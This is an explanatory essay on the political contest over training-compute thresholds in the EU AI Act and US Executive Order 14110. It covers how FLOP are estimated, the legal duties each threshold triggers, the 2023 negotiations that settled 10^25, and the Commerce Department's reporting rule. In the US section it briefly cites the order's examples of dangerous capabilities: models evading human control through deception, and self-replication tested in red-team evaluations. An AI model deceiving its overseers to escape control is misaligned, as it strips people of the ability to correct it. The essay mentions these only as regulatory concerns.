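# The political contest over compute thresholds in the EU AI Act and US Executive Order 14110

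## What the two numbers measure and what they trigger

Training an AI model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, and a compute threshold is the number above which a legal duty or presumption applies. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk" and places extra duties on its provider. In the United States, Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required companies to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

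### Operations, parameters and tokens

Both figures count floating-point operations, or FLOP. A floating-point operation is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers that a computer stores in a form of scientific notation. FLOP here always means a total count, while FLOPS means operations per second and describes how fast a machine runs. According to *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, an article in the German outlet Digital Magazin, even official documents confuse the two.

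Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. A language model consists of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and it learns from tokens, the words and pieces of words into which developers cut their text. Engineers usually estimate the training compute of such a model with a simple product:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens the model processes in training. The factor of six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. A second pass, backwards through the model, works out how each parameter should change and takes about four. The formula ignores some smaller terms, such as the work of relating tokens to one another across a long text. For models that use only some of their parameters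 on each token, N counts only the active ones. The estimate is accurate enough to tell 10^25 from 10^26, but less reliable for judging whether a model close to either threshold has crossed it.

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, is a convenient example because Meta published both inputs: 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion training tokens.

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

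The model's training compute is therefore 3.8 times the EU threshold and 0.38 times the US threshold. *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* attributes the same figure to RTR, the Austrian regulator. Llama would have crossed the EU threshold after about 4.1 trillion training tokens and would have needed about 41 trillion to reach the US threshold. A 70-billion-parameter model trained on the same text would use about 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below both thresholds.

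Outsiders can do this calculation only when the developer publishes the inputs. For closed models they mostly have to guess, so a rule based on training compute depends initially on the developer's own count. The formula also covers only a plain training run, and it cannot settle the dispute over whether the counting rules should include other work, such as generating artificial training data.

### The European presumption

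The AI Act regulates "general-purpose AI models", meaning models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and reserves its heavier duties for those with systemic risk. Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, a model falls into that class if it has "high impact capabilities", assessed with technical tools that include indicators and benchmarks. The Commission can also place a model there by deciding, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts, that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. Article 51(2) presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once the cumulative computation used to train it exceeds 10^25 FLOP, a figure the EU institutions agreed in the closing negotiations of December 2023.

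The number is thus only indirect evidence of risk, because compute is a proxy for capability and capability is a proxy for risk. The drafters acknowledged this in *Recital 111*, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, which describes training compute as only "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". The recital also defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models. That standard rises whenever a developer releases a more advanced model, while the 10^25 threshold stays fixed until someone changes it.

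The advantage of compute is that it is known early, whereas the full range of a model's capabilities, according to the recital, may become clear only after the model reaches the market. *Recital 112*, which the law firm Mishcon reproduces online, bases the notification procedure on the fact that developers allocate computing resources in advance and so can tell before training ends whether a model will cross the threshold. A benchmark score cannot provide this warning because a model must be built before it can be tested. Early notice matters most for models that a developer plans to release openly, because missing safeguards are harder to add once others have copies.

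Recital 111 also describes training compute as including the activities and methods intended to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". These are examples, so other activities can count too. Pre-training is the long first phase on a broad body of text, and fine-tuning is later training that adapts the model.

*Article 52*, in the European Commission's text, requires a provider to notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after its model meets the capability condition or it becomes known that the model will meet it. The two-week period can therefore start while the model is still being trained. The notification must include the information needed to show that the model meets the condition. If the Commission learns of a model that the provider has not reported, it may designate it as a model with systemic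 risk.

The provider may include a rebuttal with its notification, but it must present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model, although it meets the condition, exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The burden of proof lies wholly with the provider. If the arguments fall short, the Commission must reject them, and the model counts as one with systemic risk. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer. Because rebuttal is meant for exceptional cases, it is of little use to a company that thinks the threshold is too low for everyone, and such a company has reason to seek a change to the threshold itself.

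The Commission may also designate a model as posing systemic risk whatever its training compute, using the criteria in Annex XIII. According to Recital 111, these include the quality or size of the training data, the number of business and end users, the kinds of input and output the model handles, its autonomy and scalability, and the tools it can use. The Commission's published questions and answers add capability evaluations and present the power as a way to capture models whose impact equals that of the most advanced ones. The provider of a designated model can request a reassessment no sooner than six months after the decision, and must give objective, detailed and new reasons. If the Commission upholds its decision, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. The Commission must also publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection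 of trade secrets.

Article 53 of the AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to prepare technical documentation, give information to companies that build the model into their products, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The European Commission's guidelines treat training compute above 10^23 FLOP, a much lower figure than the systemic-risk threshold, together with the ability to generate language, as a sign that a model is general-purpose. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its parameters public, are exempt from the first two requirements unless the model has systemic risk.

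Above the line, *Article 55*, as the website RGPD reproduces it, adds four duties:

- to evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour;
- to assess and mitigate systemic risks at the level of the Union;
- to document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
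- to keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure against cyberattack.

Providers may rely on an approved code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised European standard appears. Providers that follow neither must show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025.

The drafters did not expect the 10^25 threshold to last. Recital 111 calls it an "initial threshold", and Article 51(3) obliges the Commission to amend the thresholds, and to supplement them with benchmarks and indicators, when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission decides when a change is necessary, which weakens the obligation. The article names algorithmic improvements and increased hardware efficiency as reasons for a change but does not settle whether the threshold should rise or fall, so both sides of a dispute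 can cite it. Better algorithms support lowering the threshold, because developers can reach a given capability with less computation. But as computation gets cheaper, more developers will cross the threshold, so it would have to rise if its purpose is to pick out a few leading models.

The Commission makes such a change through a delegated act, a piece of secondary law that it adopts itself. The European Commission's text of *Article 97* requires it to consult experts from the member states before adopting the act, and then to notify the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments. Each has three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. Either can stop the act by objecting, but neither can use this procedure to set a different number. If both declare early that they will not object, the act can enter into force sooner. The Commission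 holds this power for five years from 1 August 2024, with automatic renewal unless Parliament or the Council opposes it, and either can revoke it at any time.

The figure has not changed so far. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act that took effect in July 2026, left the wording of Article 51 unchanged. An undated European Commission page, *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, describes the threshold as "currently under review".

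### The American reporting rule

The US number was used more narrowly, for reporting requirements. Section 4.2 of *Executive Order 14110* (2023) required the Secretary of Commerce to impose these within 90 days under the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence. They applied to companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as models trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from the data without human labels), with at least tens of billions of parameters, useful in a wide range of contexts, and capable of high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human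 control through deception.

A company cannot easily tell in advance whether a future model will fit that description. The order therefore instructed the Secretary to define a set of technical conditions for the models and computing clusters that would fall under the reporting duty, and to update it regularly. Until the Secretary did so, three stopgap criteria applied:

- any model trained with more than 10^26 operations;
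- any model trained with more than 10^23 operations, if its training data consisted primarily of biological sequences, such as those of DNA or proteins;
- any computing cluster in a single data centre with internal networking faster than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

The order counted both integer operations, which use whole numbers, and floating-point operations, while the AI Act mentions only floating-point operations. Under the American rule, a developer could not have lowered its count by switching some of its training to integer arithmetic.

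The cluster criterion is a speed, while the model thresholds are totals. A cluster at exactly that capacity, running at its theoretical maximum, would perform 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days. It would pass the EU's 10^25 in about 28 hours and the biological threshold in under 17 minutes. Real training runs achieve only a fraction of the theoretical maximum, so they would take longer. The order covered machines as well as models because a company with such a cluster could produce a reportable model within weeks.

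Companies above the model thresholds had to report on three matters on a continuing basis. The first was their current or planned training and how they protected it from sophisticated threats. The second was who owned and possessed the model's weights (the learned parameters, which amount to the model itself) and how the companies guarded them. The third was the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous capabilities and flaws, and what the companies had done in response. Until federal guidance on such tests existed, companies were to report any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. Owners of large clusters had to disclose the clusters' existence, location and total computing power.

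Section 4.2 used the 10^26 figure a second time, in a plan for cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models on American machines. The figure was provisional there too, and under this plan a model had to meet both the compute and the cluster criteria.

Section 4.2 had no equivalent of the European rebuttal, so a company whose model exceeded 10^26 operations could not argue that the model was harmless. The Secretary also had no procedure for singling out a model below the threshold. To change which models were covered, the Secretary had to rewrite the technical conditions for everyone.

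### How automatic each threshold is

| | EU AI Act (10^25) | Executive Order 14110 (10^26) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | EU regulation, directly binding on providers | Presidential order to the Commerce Department under the Defense Production Act; revoked January 2025 |
| Effect of crossing | Presumption of systemic risk, notification, and duties to test, mitigate, report incidents and secure the model | Duty to report on training, weights and red-team results |
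| Who may change the number | The Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | The Secretary of Commerce, after consulting State, Defense, Energy and the Director of National Intelligence |
| Room for discretion | Rebuttal above the line, designation below it | None for a single model; the Secretary could redefine the conditions for all |

In Europe, a developer can cross the 10^25 threshold without a licence and continue training while it notifies the Commission and takes up its duties. The US order likewise required no licence to cross 10^26, and a developer could continue training while it filed its reports.

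The American threshold applied more automatically than the European one, but the order set it only as a placeholder and left the permanent definition to one department. The European threshold is more firmly established in law but leaves more room for judgment, since the Commission can exempt a model above it or designate one below it. A company that dislikes its treatment under the AI Act can therefore contest more than the figure itself. This makes the European case the harder test of the common idea that when a rule applies automatically, the political fight shifts to how the number is defined. If this is right, the pressure in both jurisdictions should have fallen mainly on the level of the threshold, the operations that count towards it and the power to change it, and much less on the duties that follow or on whether to have a rule at all.

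## Negotiating drafts: how the EU arrived at 10^25

On 28 November 2023 the Spanish government, which then held the Council presidency, sent the other member states a draft of the AI Act's rules for models with a threshold of 10^26 operations. A compromise text dated 6 December lowered the threshold to 10^25. Neither draft identifies who asked for the lower figure. For much of that autumn, the governments had been arguing about whether the Act should regulate models at all.

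Parliament, the Council and the Commission settled the Act in a trilogue, a closed negotiation, so the evidence of how they reached agreement is uneven. Official notes record what the presidency proposed on a given day. Leaked drafts show that a wording was in circulation, but not who wrote it or who had accepted it. Statements by named politicians and companies are good evidence of their public positions. Press reports based on unnamed sources are useful mainly for dates and the outlines of unpublished papers.

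| Date (2023) | Text | What singled out the most powerful models | Number | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 June | Parliament's position | Nothing; the same duties for all foundation models | None | Official text |
| 17 October | Spanish presidency's tiers | Training compute; reach for a separate tier | Not established | Companies' description of the paper |
| Early November | Draft by Parliament's lead negotiators | Four criteria with thresholds | Not established | Press report |
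| 18 November | French, German and Italian paper | Nothing; a code of conduct instead | None | Press reports of a leaked text |
| 19 November | Commission compromise | A tier for systemic risk | Not established | Press report |
| 28 November | Spanish presidency's redraft | Training compute; business users | 10^26; 10,000 | Official note |
| 6 December | Compromise text, version 4 | Cumulative training compute | 10^25 | Leaked text |

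### One rule for all models, then tiers

The Council agreed on its negotiating position in December 2022, days after the release of ChatGPT. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an analysis on AI-Regulation.com, member states already disagreed about general-purpose AI and avoided a clash by leaving the details to later secondary law.

Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 and put duties directly on the developers of foundation models, then the term for large models trained on broad data. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), a memo by a think tank that wanted strict rules, reprints Article 28b, which set out these duties. Every developer had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks with the help of independent experts, control its training data, test the model throughout its development, document it extensively and register it in an EU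 database. The article had no compute threshold, so developers of small foundation models had the same duties as developers of the largest.

Parliament's text did mention compute elsewhere. According to Stanford CRFM, a university centre that studies foundation models, the annex on registration covered the computing power used to build a model. Parliament wanted developers to disclose this figure but attached no other duty to it.

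The large American companies did not share a single position. In September recommendations that the lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory later put online, Microsoft (2023) preferred Parliament's approach because it dealt specifically with foundation models. The company argued that the Council's version could impose requirements written for high-risk systems on many lower-risk ones. Microsoft wanted to refine the definition, but it accepted rules for models in principle.

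Compute became a trigger for additional obligations in the paper that the Spanish presidency circulated on 17 October, a week before the next trilogue. Nyonic (2023), a German AI company that commented on the paper together with other firms, described three tiers. All foundation models would carry some transparency duties. "Very capable" ones, identified by computing power, would carry more, and a further tier would cover general-purpose systems in wide use. Nyonic's summary names FLOPS as the metric but gives no figure, and it defines FLOPS as operations per second instead of a total number of operations. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* contains the same error. The later drafts avoided the problem by defining a floating-point operation as a single mathematical operation or assignment.

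Google (2023) opposed this design in a paper published the same month. It considered thresholds based on compute, training data or user numbers unsuitable, and wanted to regulate general-purpose AI only in high-risk applications. It proposed a code of practice for developers of the most advanced models, to be written by the Commission with industry and AI experts. Raising the threshold would not have met Google's objection, because the company rejected both the metric and binding duties on models as such.

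Parliament and the Council also disagreed about who should choose the criteria. Tech Policy Press' *Will disagreement over foundation models put the EU AI Act at risk* reported that the Council wanted the Commission to define them in secondary legislation within 18 months of the Act's entry into force. Parliament considered the decision too important to hand over and wanted the criteria in the Act. Parliament's position helps explain why the Act contains a numerical threshold. If the Council had prevailed, the law would have created a top tier without one, and the dispute over the figure would have begun only after adoption.

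In early November Parliament's two lead negotiators, Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei, drafted four criteria of their own. *AI Act co-rapporteurs to pitch 'high-impact' criteria*, a privacy professionals' association's (IAPP) summary of a Euractiv report, says the criteria contained firm thresholds but does not list them. Developers' duties were also still undecided. On 7 November the presidency proposed adversarial testing for "high-impact" models and exclusive powers for the Commission to enforce certain duties on developers, according to Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023).

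### The objection to any rule for models

The talks broke down on Friday 10 November. France and Germany wanted to drop the proposed approach to foundation models, and Parliament's representatives walked out of the meeting. Five days later, in IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*, Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German member of parliament Axel Voss, recalled that when he left the room he would have put the chance of the law passing at ten per cent at most. His recollection is good evidence of how serious the breakdown was, but it concerns whether the rules would exist and doesn't mention a specific threshold. Verfassungsblog's *BigTech’s Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023) counts Italy among the governments that refused that day, while the IAPP article names only France and Germany as leading the resistance.

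Both governments argued that the rules would harm European companies such as Mistral AI, a Paris start-up founded earlier that year and advised by Cédric O, a former French digital minister. Stanford CRFM noted that Mistral complained loudly about the burden of compliance. The company wanted a complete exemption for models, according to a TechCrunch report that AIPressRoom reposted. Verfassungsblog attributes the position of France, Germany and Italy to lobbying by Mistral and by Aleph Alpha, a German developer. The governments' arguments match the companies' interests, but that doesn't show whether lobbying changed the governments' minds or gave them reasons for a view they already held.

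Mistral and Aleph Alpha had little to gain from a different threshold in the short run, because they would have stayed outside the top tier at 10^24, 10^25 or 10^26. They would still have faced the duties for all foundation models. In December 2023, The Future Society counted only six companies, none of them European, that had trained models with more than 10^24 operations: Anthropic, Baidu, Google, Inflection, Microsoft and OpenAI. A start-up that hoped to catch up with these companies could also expect to cross any fixed threshold eventually.

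On 15 November Benifei said one possible way out was to omit foundation models from the text and leave them to a future AI body and implementing acts, but that Parliament did not want to delegate the matter in this way. Three days later France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper proposing an alternative. Euractiv (2023) reported on the leaked paper the next day, and Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) relied on its own copy, so the evidence for the paper's contents does not come from a single newsroom.

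The three governments argued that the risks lay in how AI systems were applied, not in the technology itself, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through a code of conduct. Developers would publish technical data sheets listing their models' intended uses and the results of bias studies, and a European body would draw up guidelines. Sanctions would follow only after repeated breaches. The plan did not need a metric or a numerical threshold because the code would cover foundation models generally.

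DigitalEurope, a trade association of technology companies, welcomed the paper for limiting the rules on foundation models to transparency standards, according to Kelly's ITPro article *European AI startups risk being “regulated out of existence”*. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents smaller companies, wanted requirements on foundation models. One commercial argument for requirements was that businesses would hesitate to build on models if nobody had to guarantee how they behaved. The Future Society described this concern, which some start-ups and smaller firms shared.

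Stanford CRFM also listed the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the legal scholar Philipp Hacker, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Future of Life Institute among those who wanted binding requirements. Several groups favoured tiered requirements. Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia, defended tiers as a way to let competitors to the major AI companies emerge without onerous restrictions. This reversed the Franco-German argument, because a threshold high enough to spare European start-ups would place the heavier duties on their American rivals.

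Stanford CRFM accepted two tiers but wanted a different metric. In a proposal of 1 December, it argued that governments should base their scrutiny on a model's impact on society. It suggested counting the customers who pay for a model, the applications that depend on it, or the people who use those applications. The AI Office would set the threshold and could change it quickly, since so much about these models was uncertain.

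The difficulty with this proposal is that a developer can count users only after release. The centre conceded that some of its measures were hard to track for openly released models. It did not propose a threshold level, and noted that developers disclosed too little about the impact of their models.

The Commission proposed a compromise on 19 November that kept the tiers and added codes of practice for models with systemic risks. France, Germany and Italy had wanted codes in place of legal duties, but this text included both. It is unclear whether this version already had a compute figure. Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* reported that negotiators parted on 27 November without any progress on foundation models.

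### From 10^26 to 10^25

The presidency's note to the member states' ambassadors followed the next day. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), as the note was titled, shows that an earlier draft had the higher number. Its annex presumed that any model trained with more than 10^26 operations had high-impact capabilities. A second presumption, about reach, covered any model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union. A developer had to notify the Commission if its model met either condition.

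The note gives no reason for 10^26. A prominent July 2023 paper on frontier models, quoted in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, had given the same figure as an example of where "sufficiently dangerous capabilities" might begin. The US order had adopted it on 30 October. The note cites neither source, though either could have been the model for the Spanish draft.

The 10^26 threshold fit poorly with the draft's definition of high-impact capabilities, which measured them against the most advanced models. The leading models of the day had these capabilities by definition, yet The Future Society knew of no model above 10^26. It put OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 2.1 × 10^25, roughly a fifth of the threshold. On these estimates, the compute presumption would have applied to no model on the market, and the leading models could have entered the top tier only through benchmarks, the number of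 business users or an individual decision. A threshold of 10^25 would have covered two models, GPT-4 and one by Inflection that the memo marked as unconfirmed, and a threshold of 10^24 would have covered ten.

The Future Society wanted stricter duties for models trained with 10^24 operations or more. It reported that the figures under debate ranged from 10^21 to 10^26, and complained in a footnote of "unreasonably high thresholds" in some proposals. Its main argument was that compliance would cost little relative to the investment in a model. It estimated that even Parliament's demanding Article 28b would add 1.34 per cent to that investment at 10^24 operations, 0.42 per cent at 10^25 and 0.07 per cent at 10^26.

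For the smallest of these models, the estimated cost of compliance is about €820,000, compared with an investment of about €61 million. The estimate includes five extra staff for three months, an outside evaluation, documentation and a quality management system. The think tank called these back-of-the-envelope calculations, but even if the true cost were several times higher, it would be only a few per cent of the investment. This makes a lower threshold less worrying, but it does not show that models between 10^24 and 10^25 were dangerous enough to need the duties.

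The ambassadors approved a revised mandate for the presidency on 1 December, according to Agence Europe's *Member States approve Presidency of EU Council’s revised negotiating mandate*. It is unclear whether that mandate still contained 10^26. The lower figure of 10^25 appears in the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), a leaked text whose file name is dated 6 December, the day the last trilogue opened.

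Two other accounts support the date. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) relayed a Euractiv report of 7 December about a compromise document that contained the 10^25 threshold. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* relies on a text that the presidency distributed that day and the French news service Contexte leaked, which contains the same figure. The negotiators therefore had the number by the first part of the final talks, before the closing hours of 8 December.

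Several other terms changed along with it:

| | 28 November draft | 6 December draft |
|---|---|---|
| Compute presumption | More than 10^26 | More than 10^25 |
| Operations counted | "Amount of compute" used for training | "Cumulative amount of compute" used for training |
| Business users | Presumption at 10,000 | One of the criteria for designation |
| How the Commission changes the threshold | Implementing act | Delegated act |
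| When a provider must notify | Within two weeks of meeting the condition | Also within two weeks of learning that the model will meet it |
| Model evaluation | All general-purpose models | Only models with systemic risk |
| Adversarial testing | Not required | Required for models with systemic risk |
| Rebuttal | Available | Unchanged |

The change to model evaluation made the threshold more important. The November draft would have required every developer of a general-purpose model to evaluate it by standard methods, regardless of training compute. The December draft required this only of developers in the top tier, and added adversarial testing to their duties. It also exempted openly released models from most duties unless they posed systemic risk.

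Smaller developers thus faced fewer obligations, and the largest faced more. This would have suited governments that wanted to protect Mistral, because no European company was near 10^25. The drafts do not show whether this was a deliberate bargain.

The switch to delegated acts is easier to attribute. Implementing acts would have given the member states more influence over later changes, and the presidency stated in its note that it intended to insist on them. It also warned the ambassadors that the Council would probably have to concede some of these cases to Parliament, which wanted delegated acts. The Council therefore gave way on the power to change the threshold.

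No comparable trail exists for the number itself. The record shows when 10^26 became 10^25, but not whether Parliament, the Commission or the presidency proposed the change. Parliament could plausibly have pushed for it, since it had wanted strict duties for every foundation model and criteria written into the Act. But the leaked draft marks its changes against a "Commission compromise proposal v2", which suggests that the Commission was closely involved in the drafting. Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions* also points to the Commission's influence, describing the provisional deal on foundation models as close to the Commission's proposal. The presidency was involved too, as it distributed the text of 7 December.

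The leaked draft also shows signs of haste. It allows the AI Office to classify a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to those in "points a) and b)", wording that comes from the November version, where point b) was the test of reach. In December that test was gone and point b) was the AI Office's own decision, so the clause referred to itself.

### The Commission's explanation and the French objection

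After the deal, the Commission explained the figure to journalists in a briefing that Natasha Lomas of TechCrunch reported on 11 December in *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time*. An unnamed official said that, on the information available, they had picked a number that could roughly capture the frontier models of the time. The official cited scientific literature that placed the most modern models around this level, but would not confirm that GPT-4 or Google's Gemini exceeded it. Companies would have to measure their own compute because they were best placed to do so.

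This explanation fits The Future Society's estimates, on which 10^25 captured the leading models and 10^26 captured none. However, it was given after the event and does not show who had rejected the higher figure. It also ties 10^25 to the compute that leading developers had reached by the end of 2023, rather than to the point at which models become dangerous. The July paper had linked its example of 10^26 to dangerous capabilities, but *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* soon found it unclear how the lower European figure related to them. It also expected any such threshold to become less useful over time, because smaller models trained on more and better data could already outperform larger ones.

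The December agreement did not end the French resistance. Eunews reported that Carme Artigas, who negotiated for the Spanish presidency, said as the last trilogue opened that technical work would continue into the spring even if the institutions reached a deal. President Emmanuel Macron criticised the agreement within days, arguing that Europe risked regulating technology it would not produce, and France withheld its support while officials completed the text. The ambassadors of all 27 member states approved it on 2 February 2024. The 10^25 threshold, the rebuttal provision and the Commission's power to amend the figure by delegated act were unchanged from the leaked December draft.

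## Executive and rulemaking records: the US 10^26 threshold from order to revocation

Executive Order 14110 gives no reason for choosing 10^26 operations. President Biden signed it on his own authority, so Congress never debated the figure, and the White House published no drafts that would show when the figure entered the text. The evidence on the figure's origin consists of a press investigation, an earlier research paper and some later remarks by officials, none of which names who proposed it.

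### Where 10^26 came from

The press investigation concerned the RAND Corporation, a think tank that does much of its research for the US government. According to Lifeboat Foundation's *Think tank tied to tech billionaires played key role in Biden's AI* (2023), which reposted a news summary, RAND researchers were "a driving force" behind the order's reporting requirements. RAND had taken more than $15 million that year from a group financed by a co-founder of Facebook. DailyAI's *AI-denktank RAND speelde een sleutelrol bij het opstellen van Biden's Executive Order* (2023) names the group as Open Philanthropy and also credits RAND with a critical role in drafting the order. Both articles repeat Politico's reporting, so they count as one source. They discuss the reporting requirements as a whole and do not show that RAND chose the 10^26 threshold.

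Three months before Biden signed the order, a July 2023 paper on frontier models had used 10^26 as an example of where dangerous capabilities might begin. Its authors included researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind as well as academics. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) reports that various scholars and AI developers had supported some kind of training-compute threshold. White House staff may well have taken the figure from the July paper, but this is an inference from the matching number and the dates.

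GPT-4, the leading model of the time, was trained with an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 operations, about a fifth of the American threshold. Commentators soon inferred from this that the White House had wanted to spare existing models and cover the next generation. Some guessed, without offering evidence, that the leading developers had negotiated the figure in private.

The Commerce Department later confirmed part of this. It wrote in its proposed reporting rule, published in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September 2024, that the threshold "currently exceeds all or virtually all models in use". The department cited an April 2024 survey of large models and made the point to show that the rule would not burden small businesses. It is therefore well documented that 10^26 lay above nearly every existing model, but only probable that the White House intended this. The Commission, by contrast, said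 it had picked 10^25 to capture the frontier models of the day.

### The Defense Production Act and the charge of overreach

To require regular reports from private companies, the order relied on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War. Section 705 of the Act allows the president to obtain information from companies by regulation, subpoena or other means, as may be necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. It explicitly covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. Presidents had delegated this power to the Commerce Department, whose export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), exercised it. The order's plan for cloud providers relied instead on emergency powers over foreign transactions, according to the text in the Federal Register.

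BIS explained the connection to defence in the proposed rule. Makers of military equipment, signals-intelligence devices and cybersecurity software already used AI, and dual-use foundation models could make their products more effective. BIS said the government therefore needed to know which companies were building these models, in case it had to stimulate development. The government also needed to know whether the models were reliable enough for military use and whether attackers could disable or manipulate them, which made companies' safety tests relevant to military supply. It also had to prepare the defence industry for adversaries who might use such models to develop weapons.

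Critics replied that the government was stretching an emergency production law. Bullock (2024) examined this objection in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, written for the Institute for Law & AI. Earlier governments had mostly used section 705 for one-off surveys of particular industries, including one of the AI industry in 1994. Under the new rule, BIS would collect information indefinitely and could change its questions as the technology developed. In 1992, President George H. W. Bush had already warned that collecting industrial data under section 705 in peacetime would intrude inappropriately into the lives of business owners and workers.

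Bullock nevertheless considered the legal case against the rule weak. The Act does not limit section 705 to one-off surveys, and Congress had widened the Act's definition of national defence to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. Presidents of both parties had used the Act for purposes far from weapons production, such as supplying California with natural gas in the energy crisis of 2000–2001 and blocking Chinese purchases of American semiconductor companies. Those uses relied on other parts of the Act, so they support a broad reading of the statute more than they support this use of section 705. Bullock's stronger point is that section 705 is broadly worded. He accepted that critics could reasonably call the rule bad policy.

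No court ruled on the objection before the revocation. Bullock expected that only a company subject to the reporting duty could sue, and the leading developers showed no wish to do so. Raising the threshold to 10^27 operations would not have answered the objection, because the rule would still have needed the same legal basis.

### The proposed reporting rule

On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's 90-day deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies that it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. The September proposal would have replaced this single survey with a permanent routine. It kept the main number but changed several of the criteria around it:

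| | Order's interim criteria | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| General models | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | Not included; BIS planned a separate survey at 10^23 |
| Cluster's theoretical maximum | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 operations per second, "without sparsity" |
| Cluster's internal networking | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
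| Location of the machines | A single data centre | No condition |
| Timing of reports | "On an ongoing basis" | Every quarter |

BIS gave no reasons for the changes to the cluster criteria. Tripling the required networking speed would have excluded some slower clusters, but dropping the single-site condition would have brought in clusters spread over several data centres. The words "without sparsity" also narrowed the rule. Some chips can skip calculations that involve zeros, and manufacturers often advertise the higher speed that this allows. Under the proposal, a cluster had to reach 10^20 operations per second without that gain.

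Training consists largely of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third. In a note in the proposal, BIS specified that each such step counted as two operations, so a company that counted it as one would have halved its total. The proposal defined training broadly, as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, which covered both pre-training and fine-tuning. But the reporting duty applied to a "training run" above 10^26 operations, and the proposal did not specify whether a company had to add together separate runs on the same model.

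By the 15th of January, April, July and October each year, a company would have had to notify BIS by email of any training run or cluster above the thresholds, including those it planned within the next six months. BIS would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them, seven days to answer any further questions and 14 days to correct an incomplete response. After a notification, a company with nothing new to report would still have had to confirm this for seven consecutive quarters. BIS could also have asked about matters the order did not list, which made the information requests much more flexible than the threshold.

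BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the model or cluster thresholds. It expected the reports to take 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours per company if there were 15. It expected more companies to be covered as the technology advanced, but noted that the Secretary of Commerce would update the technical conditions for reporting, including the thresholds, which might limit the increase.

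### What the public comments asked for

BIS asked for comments on the thresholds, the timetable and the handling of data. In a comment signed by Hodan Omaar, the Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank that favours light regulation, argued that compute was a poor measure of risk because a small model with better performance could be more dangerous than a large one. It asked BIS to use performance thresholds and to revise them as capabilities changed, citing as a precedent draft guidelines from the government's AI Safety Institute that recommended evaluating what models can do. It also warned that informal open-source projects could find it hard to report who "owned" or "possessed" a model.

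Two trade associations asked BIS for a common way of counting compute, without asking it to change the 10^26 threshold. SIIA (2024), which represents nearly 400 software and information companies, wanted BIS to adopt the counting principles of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, because it said different methods could give different totals for the same model. CCIA (2024), a trade group for computer, internet and telecommunications companies, made a similar request. It also found the definition of a training run unclear and asked BIS to list activities that companies would not have to report. Both requests could have changed which models exceeded the threshold.

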